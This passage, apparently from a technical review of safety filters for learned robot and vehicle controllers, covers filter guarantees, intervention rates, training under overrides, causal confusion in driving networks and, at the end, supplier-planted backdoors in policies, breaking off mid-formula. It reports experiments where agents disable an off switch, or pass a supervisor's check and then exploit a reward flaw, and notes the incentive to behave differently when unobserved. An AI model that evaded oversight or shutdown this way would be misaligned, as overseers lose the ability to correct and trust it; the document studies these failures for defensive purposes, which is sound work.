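Researchers disagree about how smoothly these filters behave. Wang and colleagues say that a filter that switches controllers can cause erratic motion at the edge of the safe set, and that the optimisation gives a smoother correction. But Jäger and colleagues list rapid on-off corrections as a weakness of barrier filters. *α* may explain part of the disagreement, because a high value delays the correction so much that the filter acts almost like a switch.

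### What the guarantees assume

All three designs guarantee, under certain conditions, that a machine that starts in the safe set will stay there. Simplex's guarantee holds if engineers have verified the fallback for every state in the set. A shield's holds for any learned controller and any disturbance within the modelled range. A barrier filter's holds in continuous time if *h* meets the mathematical conditions and the executed command doesn't jump as the state changes. The proofs depend on the model, the sensors and the timing, but not on how the network works, which is why the designs suit learned controllers.

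Jäger and colleagues measured what happens when the model is wrong. They injected steering faults into a robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. With the filter looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis. The same lookahead failed on the real robot. The table below totals their counts for three circular paths and three choices of fallback.

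| Look-ahead (s) | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 |

The paper attributes the problem to physical effects missing from the equations and suggests modelling wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits. No learned part was at fault, since the researchers had injected the steering errors themselves.

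Sensing assumptions are easier to overlook. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers receive the full state of the system. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a rover whose safety monitor and neural network use the same three lidar distances. If a lidar error made a wall seem far away, both would use the wrong distance. Nesti and colleagues recorded no such error in their tests but recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

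The control loop of their other test machine, an inverted pendulum, ran every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. For the guarantee to be sound, the monitor also needed to predict the state one step ahead, but the researchers left this out, partly to save time and partly because their estimate of the safe region was cautious. The pendulum never left the recoverable region in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover the software they ran. Jäger and colleagues had more time, with a control period of 50 milliseconds. Over 81,749 decisions, their filter took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. They have not yet explained why the worst case was almost 150 times the average.

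### Retuned thresholds

A filter that is fully described at approval can become an undocumented mode later if someone changes a parameter, such as the robot's look-ahead time. When Jäger and colleagues fitted a learned controller, they set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds because 0.5 had allowed violations. They also changed how the robot estimates the curvature of its path, from using a short stretch of waypoints in the first simulations to using a long one on the real robot. The long stretch smooths out noise that would trigger needless overrides, but it can underestimate a sharp bend, so the filter may miss a real danger. Jäger and colleagues made these changes to a prototype and published them, but a company that made the same changes in a software update without revising the manual would alter the guard condition for everyone who relied on it.

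The value of *α* would be even easier to change unnoticed. An engineer who doubled it to stop the warehouse vehicle from braking early could truthfully say that the safe set was the same and the proof still held. But the vehicle would now start braking at two metres, when its operator had learned to expect braking at three.

Changing the controller can also invalidate the filter. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side thresholds small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. If a later network could command higher speeds, those thresholds would be wrong even though the filter had not changed.

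### Handing control back

A Simplex filter needs a rule for ending an override as well as one for starting it. In the original design, the main controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues' system returns control to the network automatically when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. At top speed, an override starts at 0.41 metres, and the gap between the two distances prevents constant switching. It also means that either controller may be driving at 0.6 metres, for example, depending on what happened earlier.

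In fallback mode, the rover brakes to a halt, picks a safe direction at random, turns, and drives until the network can take over. If the manual said only that the rover "stops when an obstacle is too close", a worker might walk up to it when it was about to move.

Nesti and colleagues' rover limits its speed to 1.5 m/s near a wall and to 1 m/s closer still, lifting each limit automatically as the distance grows. If it gets too close, however, it stops, and the network cannot resume until the operator acknowledges the stop. On the pendulum, the fallback takes over when an instability index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, a value the researchers chose by experiment. Jäger and colleagues tested three thresholds for handing back control and found no systematic effect on how closely the robot followed its path. The exact threshold may therefore matter little on some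 machines, but an operator still needs to know whether the controller will resume by itself.

In Corsi and colleagues' method, a robot that discovers an obstacle keeps its old shield until it reaches a state that the new shield covers. Until then, the old shield treats everything the robot has not yet seen as unsafe. Two robots in the same place may therefore be under different shields if they arrived by different routes.

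### When no command is safe

By definition, a valid barrier function leaves at least one acceptable command whenever the machine is inside the safe set. But the machine can end up outside it. If a box falls 0.8 metres in front of the warehouse vehicle, *h* drops to −0.2 metres. With *α* at 2 per second, the constraint then requires braking at 2.4 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, so the optimisation has no solution.

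If the filter's optimisation fails, the software's response depends on code that may not appear in any manual. It could brake fully, repeat its last command or pass the proposed action through unchanged. Full braking would do the least harm here, while passing the action through would remove the filter when the vehicle most needed it. Gao and colleagues list a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements, and Jäger and colleagues point out that a slow solver can also compromise safety. On Nesti's pendulum, a late output from the network is enough to trigger a switch, so a busy processor can cause an override even when the pendulum is stable.

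*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proves that its filter keeps a system safe at every step, provided that the filter does not intervene at the first step. An operator who switched on such a filter during an emergency could not rely on this guarantee, because the filter might have to intervene immediately.

The fallback may also be unable to undo the harm. Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas whose fallback switches off the insulin pump. This prevents a further dose but cannot remove insulin already given. The filter therefore has to act before the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low, and a patient who didn't know this might mistake the missing dose for a fault.

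### Two filters, one command

Two filters can each work correctly and still leave no command that satisfies both. Suppose one filter on the warehouse vehicle requires at least 50 per cent braking to avoid the box, while another allows at most 30 per cent so that the pallets don't slide off. If the filters act in sequence, the last one sets the final command. The vehicle hits the box if the pallet filter is last, and may shed its load if the order is reversed. A reader can't predict the outcome from a manual that describes both filters but not their order.

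Corsi and colleagues resolve such conflicts when they combine shields. They keep only the commands that every shield allows, then remove any state that has no command left. Since this can leave neighbouring states without a safe command, they repeat the removal until every remaining state has one. The combined shield is consistent, but it may protect fewer states than any of the original shields.

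Fallbacks can also interfere with each other. With a look-ahead of half a second, each of Jäger's two fallbacks kept the real robot within its limit in every test when used alone. When the filter could switch between them, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. The violations occurred when the filter switched directly to the faster fallback. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that testing each fallback separately didn't establish that the pair was safe.

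### What an intervention rate reveals

Frequent intervention can hide a poor controller. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of dangerous commands, and that one learned controller proposes such a command every 1,000 hours and another every hour. In a 100-hour trial, even the worse controller has about a 90 per cent chance of causing no accident. Over 10,000 hours it would cause about ten, while the better one would probably cause none. The accident record of the short trial would not separate them, but the number of interventions would. (A controller trained behind a filter may also come to depend on it.)

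Nesti and colleagues deliberately produced such a case by simulating an attack that doubled the speed commands from the rover's network. The rover weaved along the corridor and the filter repeatedly limited its speed, but the rover reached the end without a safety stop, so counting only stops would have missed the problem. Here too the fault was not learned, although the researchers suspect that the rover weaved because the network had never driven that fast in training.

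Intervention rates are most informative when the filter and the test conditions stay the same. Phan and colleagues ran their rover's network from 1,000 starting positions and counted the runs in which it proposed an action that would have triggered the fallback. After further training, the count fell from 100 to 8, which is good evidence that the network had improved. Comparisons between systems are much harder because researchers count different things. When the same rover ran with its filter, the fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs (4.6 per cent). A rate per run does not show how long the fallback drove, which averaged 15.6 seconds in those runs.

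Recent implementations report low override rates. *LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into run-time checks on learned robot controllers, reports rates of at most 0.5 per cent in simulation and concludes that the checks cause no spurious interventions. The evidence for this is weak because a filter that missed real hazards would also have a low rate. In the main tests, the safety software logged the violations, and an independent check covered only a pouring experiment. If a controller makes ten decisions a second, overriding even 0.5 per cent of them would mean 180 overrides an hour.

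Jäger and colleagues drove their robot three times along an urban track using a network trained to imitate a human driver. They report three interventions in all, none longer than 1.05 seconds, and a maximum deviation of 0.41 metres. They left out the overrides at the start and end of each run, which they attribute to discontinuities there. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of the network's driving, but an operator would experience those overrides too.

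The circular tests show most clearly why a filter's interventions alone are a poor measure of its performance. With a look-ahead of 0.25 seconds, the filter intervened 58 times and the robot broke its safety limit 36 times. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the filter intervened 70 times and the robot never broke the limit. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting false alarms, delay, safety margins, task success and successful recoveries. Reporting successful recoveries would have distinguished the two settings.

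## What a controller learns when its actions are overridden in training

When a safety filter overrides a network's action during training, the network learns from the result of an action it did not propose. It may learn to act safely by itself or to rely on the filter in dangerous situations. The outcome depends largely on the learning algorithm and on whether the reward is credited to the proposed action or to the filter's replacement.

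### Modified actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy that earns the most total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the machine executes each action chosen under the policy.

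The modified-action Markov decision process of Langlois and Everitt drops that assumption and draws the executed action from $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. They call the distribution of proposed actions the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. For a filter that forbids certain actions, $\mathcal{P}_A$ sets the probability of those actions to zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Because $\mathcal{P}_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before letting it act.

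*Discovering Agents* adds that when the agent picks an action, it cannot see whether an override is coming. Its policy can adapt to overrides only through training. The policy stops adapting once engineers freeze the network, even if someone later changes the filter.

### Which algorithms adapt

Many algorithms estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after executing action *a* in state *s*. After each step they adjust the estimate:

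$$
Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V' - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]
$$

Here *a* is the executed action, *r* is the reward, *η* is the learning rate, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. *V′* is the estimated value of the next state, and the algorithms differ in how they calculate it:

| Algorithm | Estimate of the next state's value |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest *Q* of any action available there |
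| Virtual Sarsa | The *Q* of an action drawn from the policy (a proposed action) |
| Empirical Sarsa | The *Q* of the action that the machine executes there |

Q-learning calculates *V′* as if the agent will be free to execute the best action next time, and the calculation does not include the override function $\mathcal{P}_A$. Overrides change how often the agent visits each state-action pair, but not what it learns from a visit. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the values of the task without overrides if the agent visits every pair infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also settles on the action with the highest *Q*.

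Empirical Sarsa learns from executed actions, so its values account for reward lost to future overrides. But when it picks the current action, it compares the options as if no override could occur now. It therefore learns to avoid states where overrides reduce reward, but not to avoid triggering an override in its current state. It may also never converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a task in which the override acts only when the policy is certain to pick one particular action, and no policy satisfies the algorithm's equations.

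Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that receive the most reward, without estimating values. Since overrides affect the reward, the search adapts to them in whatever way increases it.

### The oversight, off-switch and whisky tasks

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions on a small task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in simulation or in reality, and then either does the job properly or exploits the flaw. Proper work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

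They trained each algorithm 100 times, for ten million steps each time, and all 100 runs of an algorithm ended in the same policy:

| Algorithm | Learned behaviour | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose reality, try to exploit the flaw, and get stopped | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Pass the supervisor's check and exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

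None of the agents learned to do the real task properly. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may still be preferable, because their repeated failures show the supervisor that the reward is wrong. That seems right while the supervisor is present, but if the supervisor left, those two policies would exploit the flaw in the reward every time they reached the real task.

The other two tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which most of its actions become random. Langlois and Everitt's plots cover 15 runs per algorithm, though their appendix gives 10. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution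 strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that ignores modifications to its actions ignores both the supervisor's interruptions and the whisky's effect. On the off-switch task, some Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

These tasks are tiny, and the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, not neural networks. In a further experiment, REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method (which adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward), behaved unlike the other four. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work. Engineers train many robot controllers with more advanced policy-gradient methods, so they often won't be able to tell from the algorithm's name alone how a controller has responded to overrides.

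### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea of safe interruptibility in 2016. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. An agent that seeks them has come to rely on its supervisor, and one that avoids them may work against its supervisor. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises the formal test as whether the policy learned under interruption approaches the best policy for the task without interruption.

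How overrides affect what an algorithm learns depends on whether its estimate of the future uses proposed or executed actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* instead linked the effect to whether the algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, and the paper called them safely interruptible. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn about the policy they are following, and the paper said they were not safely interruptible unless modified. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not predict the outcome, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still converges to the same values as Q-learning.

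### An override that always wins

Suppose the warehouse vehicle is approaching a fallen box and can either brake or continue. The penalty is 1 point for braking, which loses time, and 100 points for continuing, which makes the vehicle hit the box. During training, an override always replaces "continue" with "brake", and each attempt ends after one action.

If the algorithm credits the reward to the proposed action, proposing "brake" and proposing "continue" both earn −1, since the vehicle brakes either way, and training does not favor braking. If the override also brakes a little more efficiently than the network, for a reward of −0.8, then proposing "continue" earns more, and the network learns to rely on the override to brake.

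If the algorithm credits the executed action, every attempt updates the value of "brake", and "continue" stays at its starting value. If that value is 0, it is higher than the −1 for "brake", so the network proposes "continue" on every attempt and the override blocks it each time.

| Credit goes to | Override lets through | Learned value of "brake" | Learned value of "continue" | Network proposes |
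|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Nothing | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Executed action, values start at 0 | Nothing | −1 | 0 | Continue |
| Executed action, values start at −200 | Nothing | −1 | −200 | Brake |
| Executed action, any starting values | 1 proposal in 100 | −1 | −100 | Brake |

With a hard override, an arbitrary starting value determines whether the vehicle would brake once the override was removed. In a neural network, the value of "continue" would depend on how the network had generalised from other situations, which is no easier to predict.

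The proof that Q-learning converges to the right values doesn't apply here, because it requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Engineers normally meet that requirement by making the agent occasionally propose a random action, but a hard override blocks those proposals too. Langlois and Everitt warn that this kind of exploration may fail when something modifies the actions. In their oversight task, the supervisor let some actions through. The agents explored 10 per cent of the time, so by the published formula about one simulated trial in 15 looked acceptable, and the supervisor then allowed the real action. Q-learning agents could therefore learn that exploiting the flaw earned a reward of 3.

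Orseau and Armstrong's scheme deals with this by limiting interruptions. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of interruption stays below 1 for long enough that learning converges, and approaches 1 in the limit. How fast it approaches 1 affects how often the vehicle continues. Suppose the override lets the *t*-th proposal to continue through with probability 1/*t*. The expected number of times the vehicle continues is then 7.5 in the first thousand proposals and 14.4 in the first million, and it grows without limit. With probability 1/*t*², the expected total never exceeds 1.65. The vehicle collides each time it continues, so it is sensible to allow this only in a simulator.

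### Credit for the proposed or the executed action

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part that estimates values, on executed actions. Otherwise, the critic attributes outcomes to actions the machine never performed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the filter as part of the environment, so the reward is credited to the proposed action.

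Crediting the proposed action and crediting the executed action can both be right, because they measure different things. Crediting the proposed action measures how well a proposal works with this filter in place. Crediting the executed action measures what a command does to the machine, but leaves the blocked commands unmeasured. The choice can even reverse an algorithm's behaviour. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would have avoided the whisky if it had observed its actions before they were modified.

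Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not reduce performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it always returns a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. A policy that is close to optimal in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, earns almost as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety limit. But the reward depends only on the filter's output, so a policy can be optimal even if it proposes an unsafe action at every dangerous moment. In the braking example, proposing "brake" and proposing "continue" are both optimal.

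The experiments used a simulated car, with two tasks and five training runs per method. A filter that simulated the consequences of each proposed action allowed no safety violations during training. A less reliable filter, based on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some, but fewer than the methods without a filter. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

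The proof requires a perfect filter that never changes, which engineers can rarely build for a complex machine. *FAITH* (2026) trains its filter from data and lets the policy adapt to the interventions. It states that the learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the equivalence does not guarantee anything about the deployed controller.

### Removing, adding or altering the filter

There are good reasons to train with a filter. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained with and without shields. On a task with lava to avoid, the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. On a task with a pursuer, the unshielded agent never learned to escape.

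The evidence on dependence is mixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a planner for a drifting car and plotted the filter's corrections in three episodes. The corrections were heavy early in training and became smaller and rarer later, so the planner was learning to propose acceptable paths. In the early episodes, though, large errors still built up and ended the run despite the filter. The planner therefore faced consequences for some of its bad proposals, which the network in the braking example never does.

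In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove the filter after training. They warn that a policy trained with a filter alone may never internalise the safety constraint, so they also add a safety term to the reward. They report that a humanoid robot trained with both avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This is encouraging evidence for the combination, but it does not show that a policy trained with the filter alone would be safe once the filter is removed.

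Adding a filter to a finished controller can also go badly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach a line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They compared a policy trained and deployed with a filter against four kinds of policy trained without one, which they tested first without the filter and then with it. The table shows the percentage of simulated games won. In the asymmetric game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

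| Training method | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, filter | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at a violation | 68.1 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 51.3 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4 | 41.6 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3 | 30.6 | 37.6 | 40.5 |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | 63.0 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 44.6 |
| Training with the filter | | 77.5 | | 76.5 |

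In the symmetric game, adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, which Wu and colleagues report as the maximum change. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the first method's win rate by 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without a filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play.

Safety also depended on the training. In the asymmetric game, the policy trained with the filter avoided violations in 87.9 per cent of games, while the four others, using the same filter, did so in 69.1 to 76.6 per cent. An imperfect filter's safety record with one controller is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another. Wu and colleagues did not test their own policy without the filter, so the experiment does not show whether the policy depends on it.

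Adding a safety filter after training is not always harmful. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) added a filter to policies already trained by imitation and found that it let a strong policy work without unnecessary overrides. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, notes that such a shield may lower performance by forcing a safe but inferior action in dangerous situations. The effect probably depends on how often the filter rejects the trained policy's proposed actions.

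Altering a filter is harder to notice than adding or removing one. Suppose the warehouse vehicle trained with a filter that brakes 1.6 metres from an obstacle, and its network learned to rely on the filter to brake. An engineer later shortens the distance to 1.2 metres to reduce needless stops, assuming that the network does most of the braking. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle would now hit the box at 0.9 to 1.3 metres per second. Both the network's reliance on the filter and the new setting would contribute to the collision. The engineer might have read the filter's full documentation, which would describe when the filter brakes but not that the network had stopped braking on its own.

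### Penalties for interventions

The usual remedy is to penalize the network for each override. Yang and colleagues describe earlier methods that apply a fixed penalty and others that apply a larger penalty for a larger correction. They warn that penalties used without a filter can be sensitive to the chosen weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a broader version among three common ways to combine learning with a filter. In that version, training also accounts for the size of the filter's corrections or the remaining safety margin, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

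In the braking example, any penalty breaks the tie in favour of "brake", as long as the algorithm applies it to the proposed action. If the override brakes more efficiently, reducing the reward by only 0.8, the penalty has to exceed 0.2 to make the controller prefer "brake". Applying the penalty to the executed action would be harmful, because it would lower the value of "brake", the only action the vehicle ever executes, and leave "continue" at its starting value.

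Penalties also create an incentive to avoid interventions by any available means. Langlois and Everitt distinguish policies that move to states where overrides are less restrictive from policies that change their immediate behaviour to avoid triggering an override. If a filter checks every command, changing immediate behaviour may simply mean driving more safely. Penalties from a human supervisor who watches only some of the time are riskier, because the policy could get more reward by behaving differently when unobserved.

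### Logs that do not mark interventions

Engineers often train a new controller on records of an old one, either by imitation or by estimating which actions led to good results. If the records contain only executed actions, the supervisor's commands look like the network's own. In the following invented log, the warehouse vehicle approaches an object 10,000 times, and a supervisor brakes whenever the network has left it too late:

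| Executed action | Chosen by | Approaches | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Network | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Brake | Supervisor | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Continue | Network | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |

Without the second column, braking has a collision rate of 3.7 per cent, more than seven times the rate for continuing. The supervisor braked because a collision was already likely, so an algorithm that attributed the higher rate to braking would wrongly learn that braking is dangerous.

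*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the general problem with a lawn sprinkler. Records of days when the sprinkler was on also reflect the season, which affects when people use it. Turning the sprinkler on regardless of season breaks that link. In the paper's notation, the probability of an outcome given an observed action, $p(y \mid a)$, can differ from its probability when someone sets the action, $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$. A controller needs to learn the second probability, but it learns the first from a log that doesn't mark overrides.

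A network trained to imitate the executed actions will learn the supervisor's late, hard braking along with the old network's timely braking. Imitating only the proposed actions would be worse, because the new network would then learn the 300 failures to brake. The test team would know about the interventions, but the team that trained the next controller might not.

If that team logged both the proposed and executed actions, and recorded who or what chose the executed one, it could separate the cases. It could then keep the supervisor's commands as training examples, shifted earlier in time, or leave them out. The case for logging both actions rests more on this kind of reasoning than on experiments. Some interventions would also need more explanation. If the supervisor braked because a worker shouted, and the vehicle has no microphone, the log will contain an intervention with no visible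 cause unless the supervisor adds a short written reason. For an automatic filter, the log would need the filter's version and settings at the time, because the same proposal might have passed under an earlier threshold.

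## Suppression conditions inside the trained network

A network can learn to withhold a command even when every action in its training log is labelled correctly. Engineers train many driving networks by behaviour cloning: they record what an expert saw and did, and adjust the network until its outputs match the expert's actions. The network may match them by using a clue that has nothing to do with the expert's reasons. If the clue or the reason occurs without the other on the road, the clue acts as a guard condition that nobody wrote.

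### The inertia problem

Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a log records ten frames a second. The car is stationary in 300 frames, and the driver presses the throttle only in the last one. A network that never applies the throttle at zero speed matches the driver in 99.7 per cent of these frames. But once the car stops, the network can never start it again, because zero speed suppresses the throttle and the car stays at zero speed without it.

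*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) called this the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". They learned to imitate a program that could read the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, so careless demonstrations are unlikely to explain the failures. The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, with four random seeds for each amount. They counted an inertia failure when the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before its time ran out.

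These failures became more common as the training data grew. The results for timeouts of every kind, inertia included, give a sense of scale. These tests used empty roads:

| Test conditions | Timeouts after 10 hours of data | Timeouts after 100 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Training town, new weather | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town, training weather | 12.7% | 7.7% |
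| New town, new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The extra data did reduce timeouts in the new town when the weather was familiar. Stricter obedience to traffic lights does not explain the jump to 42 per cent, because in that test the 100-hour network crossed lights on red 78 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the 10-hour network. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the problem to data that grew faster in quantity than in variety, so that the most common behaviour dominated.

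Their remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to use visual cues such as a clear road or a green light. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still froze. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports cutting inertia by more than 75 per cent with a network that identifies the causes of the expert's actions and relies on them. It also warns that a fix that only speeds the car up may cause collisions. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes training a network explicitly to predict whether the car should stop or go. This nearly eliminated timeouts, although some cars still stalled at traffic lights. A stalled car could start again when other vehicles moved,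 so training had produced an exit condition as well as a guard.

*TransFuser* (2022), a driving network that combines camera and lidar data, uses a hand-written rule to work around the problem. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, the software sets a target speed of 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds, which moves the car at most six metres. A second rule cancels this creeping if the lidar detects anything just ahead. The 55-second threshold is meant to exceed the expected wait at a red light, but at an unusually long light with nothing in front, the car could creep forward on red. Someone who read only the code would see the creeping rule but not the learned condition that made it necessary.

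### Causal confusion

Inertia is one case of causal confusion, in which a network treats a correlate of the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains this with a hypothetical car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. If the driver brakes for three seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, the light is already on in 29 of the 30 frames. The rule fails only in the first frame, when braking has to begin. With no driver to press the pedal, the light stays off and the network never brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

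De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained networks on the same demonstrations with and without a record of the expert's previous action, which in the games was a small number printed on the screen. The networks given this record either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network with the record predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but scored lower when it played, so choosing between the two by prediction error would have selected the worse controller.

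De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far. It needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence alone, but the network without the history did better on all three driving measures.

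Prediction error cannot reveal that a network relies on the wrong input while that input and the true cause occur together. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then ran it on the task with different subsets. For the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Some of those runs use the wrong inputs, so for a real vehicle they should be done in a simulator.

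### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge. The remedies it lists include randomly hiding the car's past motion during training so that the network cannot rely on it. *Not All History Helps* (2026) argues that the amount of history matters less than whether it is still reliable, and presents a planner that suppresses history it estimates to be unreliable.

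The best recent evidence of learned guard conditions comes from paired tests. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, and one contains a single targeted change. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent, relative to the unchanged routes. The table shows how three models coped with altered roadworks, on a scale to 100 that combines success rate and driving quality:

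| Model | Change to the roadworks | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Cones removed, large warning sign left in place | 100 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ | Main warning sign removed | 33 | 0 |
| SimLingo | Main warning sign removed | 76 | 56 |

PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its collapse. It had learned to change lanes for cones and did not do so when they were absent. The same association also made it swerve around a mailbox that the researchers put on the centre line, where a cone might stand, although its path was clear. TransFuser++ did badly even with the sign in place, so its fall to zero is weaker evidence of suppression. But in another test it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed.

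A hand-written controller with access to the simulator's data scored 95 on the changed routes, so the tasks were solvable, although the researchers had extended the controller to handle them. The four strongest learned models also coped fairly well when they only had to slow or stop for something unfamiliar, losing 7.2 per cent on average. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation.

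In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant objects influence SparseDrive, a published driving planner, using 81 frames of real driving footage. They deleted detected objects one at a time from the input to its planning stage and measured how much the planned path changed. Deleting objects that could physically affect the car changed the path 9.5 times as much, on average, as deleting objects that could not. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in a frame typically changed the path as much as deleting an average relevant one. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner sometimes relies heavily on irrelevant objects.

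That conclusion may be too strong, because it compares a maximum with an average. With about 50 objects in each frame, one large value among the irrelevant ones is not surprising. The test also reset the planner's memory before every frame, so it could not detect a condition that depends on history, as many cases of causal confusion do. The warning about standard measures is better supported. Masking the objects that the method had flagged raised the planner's average error against the recorded path only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, so a developer who watched that error alone would barely notice what the planner relied on.

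### Conditions that a supplier plants

In these driving studies, nobody had put the suppression condition into the learned component at fault, but a supplier can also plant one. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls all of the training, including the data and rewards, and a buyer who receives only the finished policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) assumes a buyer who can query the policy and run it in a simulator but cannot see its weights or training data. It notes that developers increasingly take pre-trained models from outside vendors and public repositories to save the cost of training.

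Chen and colleagues write a backdoored policy as two policies in one:

$$
\pi(s) =
\begin{cases}
\pi^{\text{win}}(s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{S}^{\text{normal}} \\
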